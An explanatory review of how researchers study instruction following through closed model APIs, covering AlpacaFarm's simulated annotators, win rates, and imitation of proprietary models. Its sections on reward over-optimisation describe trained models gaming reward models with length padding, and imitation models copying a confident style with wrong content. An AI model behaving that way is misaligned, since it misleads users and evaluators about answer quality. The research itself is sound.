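# Studying Instruction Following Through Closed Language Model APIs

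## What a hosted model shows a researcher

A language model is a program that takes text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes by picking one token after another. Instruction following is the task of answering a request in ordinary language, such as "What are the five most common causes of stress among people?" Researchers study how models acquire this ability, how to measure it and where it fails. Much of that work relies on models they cannot inspect. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies run these models on their own machines and sell access through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another over the internet. Research use of these models is common and in many cases growing, according to several surveys cited in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific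 Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026).

A hosted model runs on a provider's machines and answers through an API. It is also a closed model if the provider keeps the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. Anyone with the hardware can download an open-weight model's weights, keep them and run the model. A company may host an open-weight model too, and a researcher who queries it through an API can also check the result on a private copy, which isn't possible with a closed model.

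### The task and its missing answer key

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), a framework for cheap experiments on training with human feedback, defines instruction following as follows. A user supplies an instruction $x$, and a model with weights $\theta$ samples an answer $y$ from its distribution $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. An unobserved human reward function $R(x, y)$ scores the answer's quality.

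That last condition causes most of the difficulty. Unlike an arithmetic problem, the question about stress has no answer key, because thousands of answers are acceptable and some are better than others. Any measurement of instruction following therefore uses a stand-in for $R$: people's choices between answers, another model's choices, or a program that checks one property, such as whether the list has five items.

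### One request and its reply

Suppose a researcher sends the stress question to OpenAI's chat completions endpoint (an endpoint is the address and model name to which requests go). According to OpenAI's reference page, *Create chat completion*, the request must include a model name and a list of messages. A developer message contains standing instructions, such as "You are a helpful assistant" in OpenAI's example, and a user message contains the question. The researcher can also limit the length of the answer, set a temperature and request log probabilities.

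Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. If the model gives token $i$ the probability $p_i$, sampling at temperature $T$ uses

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_k p_k^{1/T}}.$$

If a model gives "work" a probability of 0.6, "money" 0.3 and "health" 0.1 after "The most common cause is", those probabilities stay the same at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.5$ they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at $T = 2$ they flatten to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. OpenAI's API accepts temperatures from 0 to 2 and defaults to 1. Near 0, the most likely token is almost always chosen, but identical requests can still return different texts.

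A log probability is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to a token. For "work", which had probability 0.6, it is $\ln 0.6 \approx -0.51$. Summing these values over an answer's tokens gives the log probability of the whole answer. On request, the endpoint returns log probabilities for the tokens it generated and for up to 20 of the most likely candidates at each position. The text shows only "work", while the log probabilities also show that "money" was half as likely. Estimating that from text alone would take many repeated requests. Prompting the model to state its confidence is a poor substitute because, as Michaelov and colleagues point out, the number it generates is not guaranteed to match the distribution it computed.

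OpenAI's strongest models are losing the temperature and log-probability settings. Many recent models write a long stretch of hidden working, called reasoning, before they answer. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Using GPT-6*, tells them to remove both settings from a request unless reasoning is switched off. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as its most capable model, has no option to switch it off. A researcher who wants probabilities from this family therefore has to study a less capable model, such as GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of the family, with reasoning switched off.

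The reply contains the answer, the model's name, token counts and a reason for stopping, which is worth keeping. If the answer about stress lists only three causes, "length" means that the researcher's cap cut it short, "content_filter" means that OpenAI's filters removed something, and "stop" means that the model ended the answer itself. Only "stop" looks like a failure to follow the instruction. OpenAI also used to return a fingerprint of the configuration behind the model so that users could notice changes to it, but has now deprecated both that field and the seed setting that made repeated answers more alike.

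### What stays behind the endpoint

The text comes from a served system, which includes the language model and everything else that helps produce the reply. Michaelov and colleagues list other components that may surround the model: a system prompt that the provider puts before the user's message, filters on the output, web search, hidden reasoning, and a token-selection procedure that the provider may not describe. The provider may also route a request to one of several models. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that disclose the route in their API replies. The researcher also cannot see the weights or the training data.

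Researchers pay for a model's reasoning tokens and can count them, but can't read them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* explains that these tokens are invisible through the API, although they take up room in the model's context, the span of text it can work with at once. If a reply reports 900 output tokens, of which 700 were reasoning, the researcher can read only the 200 tokens of the answer.

Suppose the served system returns four causes of stress when the user asked for five. The error may come from the model's weights, a hidden system prompt with an instruction to be brief, or a router that sent the request to a weaker model. The request log is consistent with all three, so it supports a claim about the served system but doesn't show which part caused the error.

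### Names that move

The model name in the request selects the system that responds. An alias is an undated name that the provider can point to a new version, so a study that uses one may begin on one model and finish on another with no change in its code. A snapshot is a dated name, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, that the provider intends to refer to one fixed version.

Providers often change the model behind a name. OpenAI's *Changelog* records four updates to the model behind chat-latest between 24 June and 24 November 2026. Abraham and Bucknall used release notes from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, to trace ten documented releases under the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. All nine providers they studied offer some versioned or dated identifiers, but only five document how to pin a snapshot, and two list the snapshot each alias currently points to.

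The form of a model's name doesn't reliably show whether it refers to a fixed version. Anthropic's identifiers have carried no date since the Claude 4.6 generation, yet they refer to fixed versions. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra*, its catalogue entry for that model, that snapshots keep behaviour consistent, but the only identifier listed there is the undated gpt-6-astra. A name can also stay the same while something around the model changes. On 25 September 2026, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, kept both names, and advised users with image inputs to rerun their evaluations. The name in a reply is little help in detecting unannounced changes, because it is the provider's own statement and Abraham and Bucknall found no public means of verifying it.

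### Learning from answers and from choices

Models are trained to follow instructions with two kinds of data. One is demonstrations, which are pairs of an instruction $x$ and a good answer $y$. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to make these answers more probable, by maximising the sum of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the pairs.

The other kind is the pairwise preference, a record of which of two answers an annotator likes better. Dubois and colleagues print two answers to the stress question. The first, $y_0$, is a single sentence that names "work, money, relationships, health, and family". The second, $y_1$, comes from a model with further training and is a numbered list that explains each cause in a sentence or so. The annotator's choice is a bit $z$, equal to 1 if the annotator prefers $y_1$.

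From many such bits researchers can train a reward model $\hat{R}$, a second network that scores answers and so approximates the unobserved $R$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, turns scores into the chance of a choice:

$$P(z = 1) = \frac{\exp \hat{R}(x, y_1)}{\exp \hat{R}(x, y_0) + \exp \hat{R}(x, y_1)}.$$

If the numbered list scores 1.5 and the short sentence 0.5, the formula gives the list a 73% chance of being chosen. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Further training can then push the language model towards high-scoring answers, which also teaches it whatever the annotators favoured, including length.

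### Win rate and agreement

The same kind of choice serves for evaluation. Take $N$ instructions, collect one answer to each from the model under test and one from a fixed reference model, and let $z_j = 1$ if the annotator prefers the tested model's answer on instruction $j$. The win rate is

$$W = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} z_j.$$

When a language model makes these choices in place of a person, researchers need to know how closely it tracks people. Dubois and colleagues asked three people about each pair and took the majority choice $h_j$. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the model's choice matches it:

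$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[z_j = h_j].$$

Random guessing would score 50% on average. In AlpacaFarm, one person matched the majority of three others 66% of the time.

Here is an invented case with eight instructions and two model judges.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Win rate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
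| Judge A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Judge B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% |

Both judges disagree with the human majority twice. Judge A's errors cancel out, so its win rate is exactly right. Both of Judge B's errors favour the tested model, so it reports a win rate of 75% where people would report 50%. In general, a judge's win rate can differ from the human one by as much as $1 - A$, and agreement alone does not show how large the difference actually is. A judge that consistently favours long answers will err as Judge B does whenever the tested model's answers are longer than the reference's.

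### Four roles for one model

A hosted model can enter a study at four points, and the stress question can pass through all of them.

A researcher can use a hosted model to write training answers, sending it questions and saving its replies in a file of demonstrations. The researcher then fine-tunes a smaller model on the file and claims that training on these answers produced the smaller model's behaviour. This claim depends on the text in the file, so another laboratory can repeat the training years later without the hosted model, though it can no longer get more answers from that model.

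A hosted model can also supply preferences. It receives a question with two answers, such as a short sentence and a numbered list, and returns its choice. Researchers call a model in this role a simulated annotator. Anyone can save its choices to a file. But if a study claims that a training method would work with human feedback, the model's choices must resemble human ones, and showing that requires human labels for comparison.

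A judge gets much the same prompt for a different purpose. It chooses between an answer from the newly trained model and one from the reference, and the choice counts towards a win rate. Researchers use these win rates to rank models by how well they follow instructions. Each model added to the ranking needs new comparisons, so the researcher must query the endpoint again, and the win rates are comparable only if the endpoint still serves the same judge.

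When the hosted model is the subject, the researcher studies its reply, perhaps by counting the causes it lists. If 96 of 100 requests sent on one day return correct lists, the saved replies fully support the claim that the served system did this on that day. A researcher who claims that the model follows such instructions in general assumes that later requests will reach the same system. Crediting the weights also requires assuming that no hidden prompt or filter produced the result.

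Studies often combine these roles. Dubois and colleagues used prompted OpenAI models to label training pairs and to judge the results, and GPT-4 was also one of the systems they tested. They found that simulated annotators favour answers from the model they are built on, so readers have some reason to discount GPT-4's score when GPT-4 is one of the annotators.

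## Simulating human preferences: AlpacaFarm

In 2023, Dubois and colleagues tested whether simulated annotators can stand in for people. They ran a set of training methods with preferences from hosted OpenAI models, ran them again with preferences from paid crowdworkers, and checked whether the methods ranked in the same order. They wanted researchers to be able to compare many methods cheaply in simulation and pay for human feedback only on the best ones. They said that training a good model on simulated preferences was not the goal. A simulator can rank methods correctly even if the models trained on its preferences are mediocre, which is roughly what happened.

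The models in this experiment are several generations old, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the ones that supplied the preferences, so the numbers are only of historical interest. The design is still worth studying because it used human and simulated feedback in parallel, from training through evaluation.

### Data and starting model

The instructions came from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions with answers that members of the same Stanford group had released. The group used 10,000 of these as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning and another 10,000 to collect pairwise preferences. It set aside 20,000 without labels for methods that generate new answers during training and 2,000 for tuning, and kept the rest in reserve.

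Every method started from the same model, SFT 10k, which the group made by fine-tuning LLaMA 7B, Meta's open-weight model with seven billion parameters, on the 10,000 demonstrations. The group then sampled pairs of answers to the preference instructions from SFT 10k, and both crowdworkers and simulated annotators chose the answer they preferred in each pair.

### The pool of annotators and its noise

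AlpacaFarm has a pool of 13 simulated annotators: five use GPT-4, four use ChatGPT and four use Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts differ in their worked examples, the number of pairs presented at once and the required output format. One GPT-4 prompt includes an instruction to prefer long answers, and another includes an instruction to prefer short ones. All 13 annotators run at temperature 1, so the same annotator can give different preferences for the same pair. Most of the disagreement within the pool came from differences between the underlying models, and much less came from the prompts.

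The models tended to favour whichever answer came first, so the group randomised the order. ChatGPT often declined to choose, with replies such as "Neither is better, this depends on personal preferences". Two remedies were to make tokens like "Neither" and "Both" less probable through the API, and to ask for a short explanation followed by a true-or-false field.

The group also flipped 25% of the training labels at random. In practice, it replaced half of the labels with random choices, which match the annotator's choice half the time, so a quarter of all labels end up reversed. This also halves the labeling cost, because the random labels don't require querying a model.

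If an annotator agrees with the human majority at a rate $A$, and a fraction $f$ of its choices are flipped at random, the new agreement is

$$A' = A(1-f) + (1-A)f.$$

Before the flips, the pool agreed with the human majority 65% of the time. With $f = 0.25$, the correct choices that are not flipped make up $0.65 \times 0.75 = 48.75\%$ of the total, and the wrong choices that are flipped to correct ones add $0.35 \times 0.25 = 8.75\%$. Agreement falls to 57.5%. Chance is 50%, so the flips cut the pool's margin over guessing from 15 points to 7.5.

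The same formula applies to win rates. A model that wins 60% of comparisons would win 55% under the flips, and one that wins 40% would win 45%. The flips move every win rate towards 50% without changing the models' ranking, which is why the group left them out when it evaluated models. But they also halve the differences between win rates, so a researcher needs about four times as many comparisons to detect a difference equally well. A reward model trained on unlimited noisy labels could still learn which kind of answer the pool prefers, but with 10,000 labels, half of them random, it will make more mistakes.

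### Best-of-n, expert iteration and PPO

The three strongest methods that went to a human trial all use a reward model $\hat{R}$ fitted to the preferences.

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ answers from SFT 10k for each instruction and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without changing any weights. With $n = 16$, the model would generate sixteen answers to the question about stress, and the user would see one. Each reply therefore takes about sixteen times as much compute to generate.

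Expert iteration moves the extra sampling into training. It runs best-of-$n$ on the 20,000 unlabelled instructions and fine-tunes the model on the best answers as if they were demonstrations. The finished model needs to generate only one answer per instruction.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, over and over. It maximises the average of

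$$\hat{R}(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $p_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its start, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving.

The group also tried methods that need no separate reward model. Binary FeedME continues fine-tuning on the preferred answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, again compared with the starting model. DPO tied with PPO in simulation, but the group did not test it with people.

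### Checking the rankings against people

The group's evaluation set combined 805 instructions from five public test sets: 252 from Self-Instruct, 188 from Open Assistant, 156 from Koala, 129 from Anthropic's helpfulness data and 80 from Vicuna. Davinci003 supplied the reference answers. To see whether these instructions resembled real use, the group also computed win rates on 200 instructions that people had typed into a public demo. Across eleven systems, the two sets of win rates were strongly correlated ($r^2 = 0.97$).

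The human preference labels came from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Of 34 workers who took a 25-question test, the researchers kept 16 who agreed with them more than 70% of the time. During the project, they dropped a worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time and deleted that person's labels. Excluding the worker least like GPT-4 probably makes the simulator look slightly closer to human judgment than it is.

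Human annotators cost $300 per 1,000 comparisons, while the simulated pool cost $12, or $6 when some labels were chosen at random. The pool agreed with the human majority 65% of the time, close to the 66% for one person. The best single GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues tried reached 68%.

Agreement on single pairs doesn't show that methods will rank the same way, so the main test was to run the whole pipeline twice. For PPO, best-of-$n$, expert iteration and Binary FeedME, the "simulated" column in the table below gives results for models that learned from the simulated pool and were evaluated by it, and the "human" column gives results for models that learned from crowdworkers and were evaluated by them. The other systems are the same in both columns, and only the annotator changes.

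| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k (all the demonstrations) | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, no fine-tuning | 11.3% | 6.5% |

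The group summarised the match with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $m$ is the number of systems and $d_i$ is the difference between system $i$'s two ranks. Two pairs of neighbours swap places. People put PPO above ChatGPT, and SFT 10k above SFT 52k, while the pool had both the other way round. Each swap adds 2 to the sum, so ten systems give $1 - 24/990 \approx 0.98$, the headline figure. Removing the systems that the group did not train leaves six systems and one swap, and the correlation drops to $1 - 12/210 \approx 0.94$.

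The lower figure is more relevant because researchers use the simulator to choose between training methods, and almost any annotator would put GPT-4 at the top and an untuned LLaMA at the bottom. Only four methods that learn from preferences were tested in both pipelines. They ranked in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. With 805 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the simulated gap between PPO and best-of-1024 could easily be due to chance. I would trust these results to separate promising methods from hopeless ones, but much less to separate close competitors.

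PPO and ChatGPT swapped places because the group had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both kinds of annotator prefer long answers. Without that limit, ChatGPT won 89% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, a later benchmark with slightly different annotators, while the PPO model won 44%. The swap between the two fine-tuned models is harder to explain, though they should perform similarly anyway.

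Win rates and the best settings did not carry over from simulation. The pool of simulated annotators gave GPT-4 a win rate nine points higher than people did, so simulated win rates are unreliable even where the ranking is correct. PPO needed a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.02$ with human preferences and 0.002 with simulated ones, so a researcher who moves a method from the simulator to human data must retune it.

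### Over-optimisation and the annotator that hid it

A reward model approximates annotators' preferences imperfectly. Suppose that annotators mildly favour detailed answers to the question about stress, and the reward model learns that longer answers are better. Optimisation at first produces fuller answers, which people like, but too much of it produces padding that the reward model still scores highly and people do not. This is called reward over-optimisation, where the reward model's score keeps rising while the true quality levels off or falls.

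Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect by treating one reward model's scores as the truth (the "gold" reward) and optimising against other reward models that only approximate it. For reinforcement learning, the gold reward follows the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $d$ measures the distance from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ depend on the size of the reward model and of its training data. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta' - 1}$, with a gain of $\beta' d^*$. The whole gain has gone by $e^{\alpha/\beta'}$, about 2.7 times as far out. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta' = 0.5$, the reward peaks at 1.36 when $d = 2.7$. If a better reward model lowers $\beta'$ to 0.4, the peak moves out to $d = 4.5$ and rises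 to 1.79. A stronger KL penalty is no substitute for a better reward model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments it brought no measurable improvement in the gold reward available at a given distance.

Win rates rose and fell in the same way with AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers. PPO did best after 40 to 80 steps of a 390-step run, and best-of-$n$ did best at around $n = 16$. The noisy pool reproduced this pattern. A single GPT-4 prompt at temperature 0 agreed with people about as well as another person would, but under its preferences win rates kept improving as optimisation went on, and best-of-1024 looked much better than PPO. A researcher who relied on that prompt would have optimised for too long and picked the wrong method.

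Dubois and colleagues traced the difference to variability. They measured how often one label differs from the majority of three others from the same source. The rate was 35% for people, 10% for GPT-4, 26% for the pool without flips, and 43% for the pool with them. GPT-4's choices are so regular that a reward model can learn them well from 10,000 examples, which leaves few errors to exploit. When the group varied the components separately, the flips had the largest effect, and training with the 13 annotators without flips produced no downturn.

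The way the group chose the flip rate weakens this evidence. They tried 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced over-optimisation. The simulator therefore reproduces the downturn partly because the group tuned it to do so. Random flips are also a crude model of human disagreement, because they reverse an obvious choice as often as a close one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the field, treats preferences as both noisy and heterogeneous. Random flips can imitate the noise, but not consistent differences between people, such as one group wanting shorter answers than everyone else.

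Later studies found over-optimisation in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve above to DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward, so removing the separate reward model does not prevent over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion weights to label the data for much smaller ones. Their formula, which accounts for both optimisation effort and the amount of preference data, explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They compare the process to picking the best of many random draws from a bell curve using only noisy comparisons. Because a model supplied all the labels, the study tests the effect of noise but not how closely that noise resembles the noise in people's labels.

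### Why the realistic labels trained a worse model

The group then tested whether simulated preferences could train a model that people like. Crowdworkers compared answers from the best PPO model trained on each source of labels with Davinci003's answers. The table also includes two measures of label quality. "Bias" is how often the majority of four labels from a source differs from the majority of four people, and "variability" is the measure described above.

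| Source of training labels | Bias | Variability | Human win rate after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0 by definition | 35% | 55% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 33% | 10% | 50% |
| Pool of 13 with flips | 35% | 43% | 43% |

SFT 10k, the starting model, won 44%. PPO on the noisy pool thus produced no improvement that people could detect, while PPO on the GPT-4 labels raised the win rate by six points. The GPT-4 labels were better for training, even though they gave researchers a misleading picture of over-optimisation.

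A simulator has to reproduce people's inconsistency, because that inconsistency damages the reward model and determines how far a method can safely optimise. Training, however, benefits from labels without the inconsistency, and the coin tosses that made the pool realistic also removed half of its information.

Noise alone can't explain the results, though, because the crowdworkers' labels were far noisier than GPT-4's and still produced the best model. Bias is a likely explanation. The crowdworkers' errors scatter around human preferences, which the final evaluation measures, while GPT-4's labels differ from those preferences slightly but consistently. The crowdworkers' model also had an advantage in the evaluation, since the same small group of workers supplied its training labels and judged the result.

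Collecting more simulated labels reduces noise but not bias. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) formalizes this. Let $g$ be the probability that people prefer one answer to another, and $\tilde{g}$ the probability that a model does. More model labels give a better estimate of $\tilde{g}$, but they don't correct any difference between $\tilde{g}$ and $g$. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the answer with a list 69% of the time, while the simulated annotators chose it 63% of the time. Even an unlimited number of simulated labels would leave an error of six percentage points. A random sample of about 60 human choices has a standard error of the same size, since $\sqrt{0.69 \times 0.31 / 60} \approx 0.06$, and a larger sample has a smaller standard error.

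### How far the results extend

Dubois and colleagues tested simple, single-turn requests, such as "Discuss the causes of the Great Depression". They did not test long conversations, or tasks in which an annotator needs expertise to spot a mistake. Every model they trained began as LLaMA 7B, so the methods might rank differently with a larger or better-trained starting model. The human preferences came from very few crowdworkers (the paper gives 16 in one place and 13 in another).

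The human annotators preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated annotators did so 64% of the time. This similarity makes the simulator more realistic, but it also makes 65% agreement less impressive, because a rule that always picked the longer answer would match individual people about 62% of the time.

Training amplified the preference for longer answers. SFT 10k's answers averaged 278 characters, and after 40 steps of PPO on human preferences the average was 683. The extra text was often wrong. Asked "Who made Berlin?", SFT 10k credited the German people in one sentence. The PPO model trained on the pool of simulated annotators wrote a long history in which the Romans conquered the city and renamed it "Berlinium", and the one trained on human preferences described Otto von Bismarck as a mayor. The group could not tell whether training had improved the models' knowledge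 or accuracy.

AlpacaFarm also assumes an annotator much stronger than the model being trained, as GPT-4 was compared with a 7B model. A company training the most capable model available has no stronger model to use as an annotator. The group left to future work the question of whether a model can usefully annotate for equally capable models.

### Human and model labels in later studies

Studies since 2023 have directly compared human and model labels as training data, with mixed results, and some found no difference. The review *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which models were trained on either AI or human feedback. Human raters had no significant preference between the two for summaries or helpful dialogue. They rated the models trained on AI feedback higher on harmlessness.

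The quality of the human labels can determine the outcome. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train a three-billion-parameter model on two public sets of human preferences, then on the same pairs with labels from GPT-4o. HH-RLHF contains conversations that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and TL;DR contains summaries of Reddit posts. The figures are win rates against the model before DPO.

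| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Human, as published | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Human, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o with targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on the original human choices and reversed every label that conflicted with its predictions, a quarter of HH-RLHF and a fifth of TL;DR. The paper's main comparison uses these cleaned labels, which beat GPT-4o's by 6.5 points on HH-RLHF. Against the original human labels, GPT-4o trails by 1.8 points on HH-RLHF and 0.2 points on TL;DR, so most of the apparent human advantage comes from the cleaning.

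The last row comes from a hybrid method. GPT-4o labels every pair, a reward model is trained on those labels, and people correct the pairs where the reward model fits its training labels worst. After several rounds, with human labels for only 6% to 7% of the pairs, the hybrid beat every other source. However, the "human" corrections came from the cleaned set, so a reward model had already shaped the answers that counted as correct. The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Using a model from outside the GPT family avoids one obvious bias, but it doesn't show whether people would have agreed.

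*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) includes human evaluation, with 250 comparisons per result from four annotators. Its labels come from a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, so the method can't be used with a closed model. On HH-RLHF, DPO did worse with the probe's labels than with 50,000 original ones, though clearly better than with random labels. IPO, a related training method, did better with the probe's labels than with the original ones. Which label source gives better results can therefore depend on the training algorithm.

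Other researchers compare reward models trained on the labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) started with a reward model trained on a small seed set and added public preference pairs screened in different ways. Screening by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be chance, while human screening raised it by 2.3 points.

In a further test of where that gain came from, the score rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had model-written notes on the task and on what a good answer needs, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines and language models to check claims. The best human labels in this study therefore came from people who had access to language models. Liu and colleagues gave each condition a different subset of the data, and those subsets alone could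 shift scores by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain may not reflect a real improvement. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers worked in much the same way as the unaided annotators, with two answers and a set of guidelines.

Training on human labels doesn't always lead to better benchmark scores. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024), a judge trained on HelpSteer2, a set of human labels, did no better on the RewardBench test than one trained on synthetic preferences. But RewardBench is an imperfect way to compare human and synthetic labels, because GPT-4 decided some of its correct answers, as Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

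To get better human labels, Wang and colleagues hired more than 6,400 annotators, required a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code, and banned the use of language models. At least three people judged each pair, and the team discarded pairs with large disagreements. A reward model trained on the English part scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, a test of telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The same base model scored 66.9% and 64.9% when trained on two earlier datasets that mix human and model labels. The datasets also differ in their instructions, answers and size, so the higher score can't be attributed to the annotators alone.

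Human annotators labelled both the English and multilingual parts, but even these labels favoured longer answers. The English reward model preferred a short correct answer to a short incorrect one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the incorrect answer was longer. For a second reward model, trained on the multilingual part, the rate fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

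## Learning from a hosted model's answers or its preferences

AlpacaFarm's models had already learned from a hosted model before anyone compared their answers, because Davinci003 wrote the demonstrations used to train SFT 10k. Many open-weight models of the time started the same way. When such a model scores higher after training, it may have gained knowledge or skill from the hosted model, picked up a style that evaluators like, or learned the preferences of the model that judges it. The score alone isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

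### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

The usual way to collect demonstrations was to pay people to write them. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had a language model write them instead. They used GPT-3, a hosted OpenAI model that could continue a text but had no training in following instructions. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each with an instruction and one worked example, and then repeated four steps:

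1. Show GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and let it continue the list.
2. Ask GPT-3 whether each new instruction is a classification task, such as labelling a review positive or negative.
3. Have GPT-3 write an input and an answer. For classification tasks it writes the label first and then an input to match, because otherwise most inputs fall under one label.
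4. Discard invalid examples and instructions that closely resemble existing ones, and add the rest to the pool.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples for about $600 in API fees. One of the researchers checked 200 of the examples and judged the answer correct and acceptable in only 58%.

The group then fine-tuned GPT-3 on its own output, which cost another $338. On 119 unfamiliar tasks, its score for word overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 scored by an OpenAI model trained on human demonstrations. GPT-3 is unlikely to have learned new facts from its own answers, which contained many errors. Before the training, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, so most of the gain probably came from learning to answer the request and then stop. This explanation is incomplete because the fine-tuning also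 ran on OpenAI's machines, and the company did not disclose which weights it updated.

Human ratings almost levelled off after 16,000 instructions of this kind. But when Wang and colleagues used Davinci003 to write better answers to the same instructions and inputs, the resulting model did 10% better in human evaluation.

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used Davinci003 from the start to generate its 52,000 demonstrations, which cost less than $500. Training LLaMA 7B on them took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. According to the notes Stanford published with the code, much of the saving came from requesting 20 instructions at a time. The group also kept only one example per instruction.

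Five of the researchers then compared Alpaca's answers with Davinci003's without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and Davinci003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, the standard error is 3.7 points, so Alpaca's true win rate could plausibly be between 43% and 58%. In AlpacaFarm's larger test, SFT 52k, a near copy of Alpaca, won only 41% of comparisons with Davinci003.

### What imitation transfers

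In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether models like Alpaca had come close to matching the hosted models they imitated. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on ChatGPT's answers, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens.

Their broad dataset, ShareGPT-Mix, contained about 50,000 conversations that users had posted on the ShareGPT website, 27,000 answers from an existing research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. The researchers collected all of this without querying OpenAI's API, so the data was free, but they could not control which version of ChatGPT wrote each answer. They built a second, narrow dataset by having ChatGPT produce 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark about Wikipedia topics.

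About 70 crowdworkers compared the broadly trained models with ChatGPT on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the best model's answers as good as or better than ChatGPT's. The prompts excluded coding because crowdworkers couldn't reliably check it.

Factual accuracy told a different story. ChatGPT scored 31 on Natural Questions, and the LLaMA models scored as follows.

| Starting model | No imitation data | Broad data | Narrow data |
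|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

Broad imitation made both models worse. The narrow data closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between LLaMA 13B and ChatGPT. Some of these changes may reflect format more than knowledge. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match with the expected answer, which favours models trained on replies of a few words over models trained to chat. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the declines to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks. But broad imitation also did not improve scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, or on HumanEval, a programming test.

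The imitation models did learn ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA did so 13% of the time, and the model trained on the most imitation data did so 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer was also a list 83% of the time, so the model had almost no room to improve on this measure. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When asked how one reinforcement learning algorithm improves on another, the best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but the content was entirely wrong. A crowdworker without training in the subject would be unlikely to notice.

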